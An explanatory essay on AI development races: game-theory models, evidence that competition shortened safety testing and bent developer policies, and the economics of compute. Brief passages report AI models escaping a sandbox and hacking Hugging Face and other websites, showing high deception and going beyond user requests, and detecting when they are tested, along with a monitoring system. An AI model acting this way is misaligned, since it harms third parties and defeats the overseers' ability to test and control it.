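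Speed may also weaken the case for caution. In Gan's scenario, one more month of delay cuts the cumulative hazard by about 11 points by giving safety researchers time to learn more. But it also means another month of living with dangerous systems, which adds 2.6 points if the whole period lasts 18 months at racing speed, and 6.4 points if it lasts nine, because the same total danger falls in half the time. Delay is still worthwhile on balance, but less so. This assumes that the danger ends once the most advanced systems arrive under human control.

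### Races with many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and a single contest decides the outcome. No team can see a rival cutting corners and respond, and no regulator can catch the rival.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and makes the team v times as fast, but a team that always skips them loses all its winnings with probability p. The paper simulates a population in which teams copy whatever has worked for others, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

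When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, two thresholds for p decide the outcome. Two teams are both better off being careful if p is above 1 − 1/v, because two careless teams would collect the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. However, the population settles on care only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 appears because a careless team wins the whole prize against a careful team and half against another careless one, or three halves in total, while a careful team wins half against another careful team and nothing against a careless one.

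If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between these thresholds, all the teams would do better if everyone were careful, but they become careless anyway. With more than two teams, this range extends upward, and even very high risks no longer make care the norm. Teams that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move don't help in a short race.

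In a long race, where the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and careful teams dominate the population unless the risk is low. Inspection also works better, because a team that regulators catch loses that round's income. In a short race, a round's income is trivial next to the prize. An intelligence explosion would bring the prize closer, which would weaken both incentives to take care.

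Han and colleagues find that below the lower threshold, the teams are better off if they all skip the precautions, so a rule requiring care would reduce their welfare. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) makes the same case against punishing every unsafe team in a short race. But these welfare figures cover only the teams, so they are little help in judging whether regulation is worthwhile when the public would bear much of the harm.

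Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about firms that deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely, but more slowly than a racing firm advances. Once either firm passes that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

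The outcome depends on how high the risk is. If the risk is high, the firms hold back out of self-interest, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If it is moderate, both racing and holding back are equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. If it is low, they race, possibly forever, moving further and further beyond the safe level. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

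This is a reason to be less pessimistic than the one-shot model implies, but it holds only if each firm knows roughly how dangerous its next step is. A firm that underestimates the risk will behave as if the risk were low.

Competition can also make firms too slow. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms choose whether to release a new system now or test it first. Releasing first brings more customers, so both may release too early. But if their systems are similar, a firm can learn whether its own is safe from the other's release, so each may wait for the other to release first. As the risk rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When the risk is high enough, waiting is the right choice, and both firms wait. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a faulty system after the first period, so it fits a flawed product better than a system that nobody can switch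 off.

### When safety gets cheaper

In the original model, safety work only slows a developer down. But customers prefer an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so developers have commercial reasons to do some safety work anyway. The pressure to cut falls on precautions that customers don't notice, such as tests for rare but severe failures.

Other models let developers choose how much to spend on safety and how much on performance. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), safety spending determines the chance of disaster, and performance spending determines how well a developer competes. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that cheaper safety methods may not make such a race safer. If a discovery makes every system safer at a given level of performance, developers can build more powerful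 systems until the risk is back where it started, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

The discovery is most useful when developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they have little room to respond by taking more risk. Careful developers have more room, so a small improvement may do less good among them than among reckless ones.

Gan calculates that if safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because developers speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across Gan's cases with better safety research, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. On these numbers, safety research is still well worth doing, but it achieves less than researchers might expect.

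Extra resources also have a mixed effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but whether it also makes the technology more dangerous depends on the size of the market. UChicago Harris reports that firms with few competitors may use the extra resources for safety as well as speed.

### When the winner doesn't take everything

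Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, but customers can switch to a later and better model. Gan therefore treats arriving early as an advantage that doesn't guarantee the main prize. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins that prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Halving the strength of the advantage (κ) lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

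Developers might also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model with a commitment by the winner to share exceptionally large profits. A loser that expects a share has less reason to fear a rival's success, so e falls. But developers have to believe the commitment, and a winner with a decisive advantage might be hard to hold to it.

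### How people play the game

All these models assume that developers respond to incentives consistently, and most treat them as equally cautious. If some are less cautious than others, those most willing to take shortcuts may get ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that more conscientious actors might then lower their standards to keep up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond by having pairs of volunteers race each other. In each round, a player could take one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also paid more right away, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

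The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind took more risks, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. And the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would act if strangers bore the harm.

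## What competition has done to safety work in practice

Role-playing games model the choices of a real developer or government more closely than the experiment with paired volunteers did. In Intelligence Rising, players run AI companies and states, decide what to research and negotiate with one another. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that races destabilized the simulated world, and that players repeatedly reached international agreements which then came under strain. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 similar tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, its scenario of an intelligence explosion.

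Such games can reveal moves that a formula leaves out, such as stealing a rival's model. They can't show how often real developers would race, because the organizers decide how dangerous the technology is, the players know they are in a game about AI, and nobody loses a job or a market by slowing down. Facilitators' impressions are also not a count of how often players raced.

Developers' actions are better evidence but harder to interpret. A company might shorten its tests because a rival is close behind, or because it has automated them. The case that competition is responsible is strongest where insiders say so, or where a company's own rules mention its rivals.

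### Less time for tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4, released in 2023, for about six months. A person familiar with the process told reporters that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run its tests.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting only days to evaluate new OpenAI models, including o3. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI did this to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts are direct testimony that competition shortened the tests.

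OpenAI described the change differently that month. The company said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It said experts would still carry out "deep dives". Both accounts can be true, since automated tests take less time and a model that differs little from the last one may need fewer of them. But automation doesn't explain why people involved in the testing complained of too few resources.

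Anthropic has also given outside testers little time. AISI had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reached no formal assessment. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo would have needed more time to interpret the results. The short schedule is consistent with a developer in a hurry, but it doesn't show on its own that rivals caused the hurry.

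The intervals between releases are even weaker evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, added two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls this pace "breakneck". But a developer whose models write most of its code could release that often even without rivals. Competition matters more for how the developer uses the time it saves, which could go to longer tests.

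### Safety rules that refer to rivals

The leading developers publish policies that set out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

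Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Experts disagreed about the new policy, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

The clause has some logic, because strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if a rival's unprotected model already helps anyone who asks to break into computer networks. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reason similarly when they join a dangerous race because they would suffer from a catastrophe even if they stayed out. Under the fourth condition, two developers that both followed this rule could not lower each other's standards, because neither would be allowed to go first. But a single careless competitor could lower the standard for both of them to just above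 its own. Competition clearly caused OpenAI to write the clause, although that doesn't mean OpenAI has relaxed any safeguard under it.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it replaced this with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself cited competition as the reason, saying that stopping alone while competitors carried on would not make anyone safer.

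A developer can also keep its rules and interpret them generously. Under the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, stronger safeguards applied to any model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to meet that threshold even after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

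The five may well have misread the question, since some of their other answers were inconsistent with the ones they gave to it. But Anthropic had a release waiting, and it rechecked the answers that stood in the way of that release. Tests would become too easy for new models even if Anthropic had no competitors, but it could then have waited for a better test.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found more rewording in August. Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for biological weapons to cover only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows these documents closely, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any frontier developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI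 had so far made good decisions about what to release.

### What departing staff said

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week. Their reasons varied; Zoë Hitzig, for example, left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.

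Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 was more directly about racing. Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He described AI companies as "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). The pressure to win, combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring the models, which now often detect when someone is testing them, finally led him to resign. He gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

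Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe, as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He didn't accuse Anthropic of carelessness, and his reply doesn't show whether the company would work differently without rivals.

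David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks it needs, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

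Competition explains only part of what Robinson described. It can account for the sprint between launches, but he also thought that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that AI companies don't know how to run a high-hazard operation. Both could also be true of a company with no competitors.

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff. Some readers of Robinson's essay thought departing employees should disclose how much stock they hold or have sold, since it is easier to criticize an industry after getting rich from it. That objection applies less to Coxon, who gave up equity. Current employees have reasons to stay quiet. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026), the company said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive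 information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, responded that the company should say what kind of information could justify dismissal.

### Delays and cancelled releases

The strongest evidence that competition does not always override safety comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, after testing a different model, Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

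OpenAI delayed training as well as a launch. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company described the cost and the delays to its research as great.

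OpenAI paused while its closest rival, Anthropic, kept going. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were also preparing for expected stock market listings. In a prisoner's dilemma like that of the two cafés, OpenAI would have kept going too. Evidently, a breach that had already happened and a written rule that applied to Astra mattered more to OpenAI than falling somewhat behind.

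The slowdown was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the August 7 warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and says the company had significantly strengthened its protections. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. The public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict a delay of about a few weeks for a developer with a small lead, which has room for some extra care but not much. A careful company might also take a few weeks to do the work if it put many people on it.

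At the end of September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Cancelling a release costs more than postponing it. But customers wouldn't have wanted such a model either, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel it. By November, Epoch AI was testing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

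Developers have held models back before. In 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to do more safety work, saying that its bar for such a model was high, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Published weights can't be recalled, so extra testing before release is more valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and its August risk report described an even stronger model that it would use only internally. Mowshowitz suggests that this model might be too dangerous to release, too specialized to sell or too helpful to competitors. A model kept for internal research still helps its developer advance, so withholding it from customers doesn't necessarily mean slowing down.

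### Spending on safety

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing resources to Superalignment, a team meant to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in 2024, saying the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Lawfare, OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike's complaint fits the expectation that competing developers cut the safety work that customers don't notice.

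By August 2026 OpenAI was spending substantial compute on a more immediate kind of safety work. Its new monitoring system scans a model's internal activity at every token during the runs it covers and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the runs it covers, which is the compute used to run the models, not to adjust their weights.

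The two 20% figures measure different things. Superalignment was to receive a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources for research, whereas the monitoring cost is a fifth of only the monitored activity. Still, OpenAI took on that cost without waiting for its rivals. The spending also has a commercial benefit, because another breach like the one at Hugging Face could badly damage its business.

OpenAI has also given independent testers early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards, so they can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. This helps testers assess the underlying risks better, but it can't make up for having only a few days to test.

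### Can safety be a competitive advantage?

Anthropic's founders hoped to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Its chief executive calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents this approach as a middle way between not building AI and building it recklessly.

Anthropic's position among the leading developers is some evidence for the first half of that hope, because its safety work has evidently not ruined it. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because customers may choose Claude for its good code, and rivals may adopt a safeguard because of their own accidents. Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. By September 2026 he wanted governments to require other frontier companies to match a safety commitment that Anthropic was making alone,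 which would have been less necessary if competition reliably rewarded safety.

Customers can reward a developer only for safety work whose effects they can see. According to Mowshowitz, models in one of Anthropic's internal evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. No customer could have noticed this by using Claude. The episode also shows that one developer's accident can be useful to its rivals, who may then look for the same fault in their own systems.

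Developers compete for researchers as well as customers. A developer that loses researchers who worry about safety may fall behind, so the fear of losing them can be a competitive reason to slow down. By mid-August OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior figures who had worked on safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. Developers have this incentive only while researchers have somewhere better to go or are willing to leave the industry.

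Lawsuits put pressure on developers when particular people are harmed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. About a month later the company introduced parental controls. The timing suggests that legal risk and publicity hastened the change, though OpenAI may have been planning it already. It is much harder to sue over a test that a company skipped if no accident has happened yet, because a court has no specific harm to examine.

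Stock market listings could strengthen the pressure for either caution or speed. Investors may want more safeguards if they have just seen a developer's models break into another company, or an earlier launch if they see a rival release a better model. Freedman expects the length of any slowdown to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for a developer to verify that its models behave as intended.

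## Why each developer gathers as much computing power as it can

In its research, a frontier developer uses compute to train the models it will release, to run experiments to find better ways to train them, and to run AI systems that do some of the researchers' work. The third use was negligible until recently. Before then, more chips allowed larger models and more experiments, but people still had to think of the experiments and write the code. As AI takes over that work, more chips also let a developer do more of it.

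### Compute as research labor

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share going to "internal coding inference" (running coding agents for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed shows the median researcher's AI use rising from close to $0 a day in February to about $600 a day in late August, which comes to $150,000 over 250 working days.

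A developer with spare chips can start another thousand copies of a model almost immediately. Hiring people is much slower, even for a developer like OpenAI, whose staff was more than doubling each year. But data centers take years to build, so a developer can add copies this quickly only if it already has the chips, can rent them or can take them away from its customers.

Chips are valuable as a reserve. If two developers automate the same share of research in the same week, the one with twice the chips can immediately run twice as many automated researchers. Neither knows when that week will come, so both have a reason to buy early. According to The Decoder, in the most extreme future Anthropic describes, AI systems fully take over their own improvement and only compute limits the pace.

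### From revenue to chips and back

Compute also helps a developer earn the money to buy more of it. A better model brings in more revenue, which the developer spends on compute for the next model. Anthropic's revenue in July 2026 was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison collected. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

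Developers can buy chips before they earn the revenue to pay for them, because investors provide the money in advance. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still finances most of developers' spending. Investors are paying for models that don't exist yet, so a developer that looks likely to fall behind could lose its funding for chips before it loses its customers.

The link from better models to more revenue is the least certain. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, says customers switch immediately when a new top model comes out, according to notes in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. But the *Financial Times* story with the revenue figures was headlined "Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive". If most customers are content with a cheaper model, a developer earns less from having the best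 one.

A developer must also divide its chips between serving customers, which earns money for more chips, and research, which improves the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, or about 40% of the total, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale shows a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The two estimates use different methods, but they suggest that Anthropic kept prioritizing research while its revenue soared. Rao also said that Anthropic won't let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes customers harder to serve.

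In the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to September 2026 measurements reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is too short to show a trend, and Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. It chose compute as one of its three measures partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

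The computing power used for customers and for research overlaps, because developers also train on some of what their models produce for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that developers report this overlap separately.

### The dispute over experiments

If a developer can run a thousand times as many AI researchers but has no more chips for experiments, how much its research speeds up depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and untested ideas pile up for lack of compute.

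The table shows by what factor research output grows when labor increases and compute for experiments stays fixed. It uses a standard formula that gives labor and compute equal weight.

| Increase in research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labor can more than double the output.

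In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add this formula to the growth equation. If σ is above 1, software alone can produce an explosion whenever r, the return to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all below 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Tadepalli's simulations, about half of which produced an explosion, leave out the compute bottleneck.

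Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the firms used much more compute per employee, as expected if compute can easily replace labor. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes.

But frontier models grew so fast that experiments close to full scale became more expensive, even though each calculation got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could afford, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

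Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by applying the same ratio to every firm and year, based on a report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year contradicts this ratio. Using the wrong ratio would distort σ only if the true ratio changed over time. The second version is especially vulnerable to this error, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

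The first version also has problems. Calculating the price of compute another way lowers σ from above 1 (2.58) to below 1 (0.89). And if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate.

How much computing power a developer needs for research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, but small experiments may reveal little about what works as models keep growing. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, a developer can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this is a one-time gain. AI researchers would remove the computing bottleneck only if they kept getting better at extrapolating.

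If σ is low, meaning research labor can't easily substitute for compute, hardware largely decides the race, because a developer with better ideas but fewer chips can't test enough of its ideas to catch up. If σ is high, better software can make up for fewer chips, since doubling the software's efficiency adds as many AI researchers as doubling the chips that run them. But more chips still add researchers, so a developer that doesn't know σ has a reason to buy compute either way.

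### What the evidence from developers adds

Automation can also make compute for experiments more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Quadrupling labor alone then makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labor and compute makes it four times as fast. A developer whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra research compute. Some of that compute may have been worth buying only because AI had made the researchers faster, so the two causes are hard to separate.

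Estimates of what faster labor can achieve without more compute vary widely. Anthropic has said that doubling its overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes, or about 40-fold if the observed gain is fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double progress.

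Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ by asking how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity, including the effect of any bottlenecks. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so doubling software efficiency again requires doubling research effort. AI progress can therefore accelerate without more people or chips only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

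Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate 9% for the period since coding agents appeared. A doubling of software then makes research about one and a half times as productive, but it would need to make research twice as productive. They stress that both figures are very uncertain and that the 9% appears to be rising.

If developers can also add new chips, progress can accelerate with a weaker software loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose a 10% gain in capability brought in 5% more revenue, and 10% more training compute raised capability by 4%. The loop through revenue would have a strength of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. With 9% in place of 15%, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the loops through revenue would have to add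 more than about 0.4. They would probably work more slowly than the software loop, and there is little data on how strong they are.

An acceleration could also start and then stall. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model depends on, the others eventually limit progress. Developers could also run short of data. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

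### Spending and commitments

Developers and their suppliers are already investing in more computing power while the dispute remains unsettled. *Fortune* reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 figure at about $410 billion. Some of the increase pays for higher prices. Amazon said it raised its plan to $220 billion because of the cost of memory, according to the newsletter The Signal. The market researcher IDC estimated that long-term supply agreements and AI orders had taken about half of the world's memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December.

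The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more than their businesses brought in. Both have other profitable products. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on selling AI, but their spending plans are just as large. OpenAI intends to spend $750 billion on compute through 2030, according to The Signal. Anthropic's filing lists about $800 billion in chip contracts, according to Downing, or roughly 12 years of revenue at July's rate.

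Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier developers from adding compute. But lenders are more hesitant in some cases. The Signal relayed reports that banks were struggling to find other lenders to share the loans for the data centers Oracle is building for OpenAI.

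These commitments make slowing down expensive. A developer that pauses its research may still have to pay for its chips, which lose value as better ones appear. It could use them to serve more customers, as Dean and Larsen propose for a coordinated slowdown. That would help cover the cost if customers were waiting for capacity, but a developer whose models stopped improving might soon lose those customers to a rival.

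Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic are planning share sales that would value each company at more than a trillion dollars. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that even executives who sincerely want to slow down face a strong market incentive not to. AI stocks fell in the week in September when the heads of the leading American developers called for a slowdown. But that same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale.

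A slowdown in AI development could also hurt the wider economy. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A government worried about a recession might therefore be reluctant to make developers slow down.

### Whether buying chips starves rivals

In the short run, factories can make only a limited number of chips, so rivals can't have the chips that one developer reserves. Large orders also raise the price for everyone else. A purchase therefore probably helps a developer both by giving it chips to use and by holding back its competitors.

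The second gain was probably small at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half, so a developer that needed more could outbid other kinds of users. Epoch AI expects the top developers' share to grow a lot within a few years, which would make them compete more directly for the same chips.

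A shortage would hurt rivals even if nobody intended it to, so high prices and large orders are not evidence of a plan to deprive rivals of computing power. Some developers supply their competitors. Google sells Anthropic access to its AI chips (TPUs), although Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. Converge Digest describes a deal that appears to give Anthropic capacity in xAI clusters that xAI was not using efficiently. Google and xAI both seem to have valued the income more than the chance to hold Anthropic back.

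### When more compute is not better

A developer can also buy more chips than it can use. Chips need enough electricity, memory and networking, and judging by the xAI deal, even a frontier developer can struggle to keep its clusters busy. A developer that commits to buying chips before securing power may end up paying for hardware it can't run. The International Energy Agency said in November 2026 that far more data centers are planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the local grids can support, and that not all of them will be built.

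Better software also reduces the advantage of having more hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to match a capability another developer had already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model within a year. The leader still benefits from having more chips, because it can use the same improvements to move further ahead, but the extra chips don't stop rivals from matching what it has already achieved.

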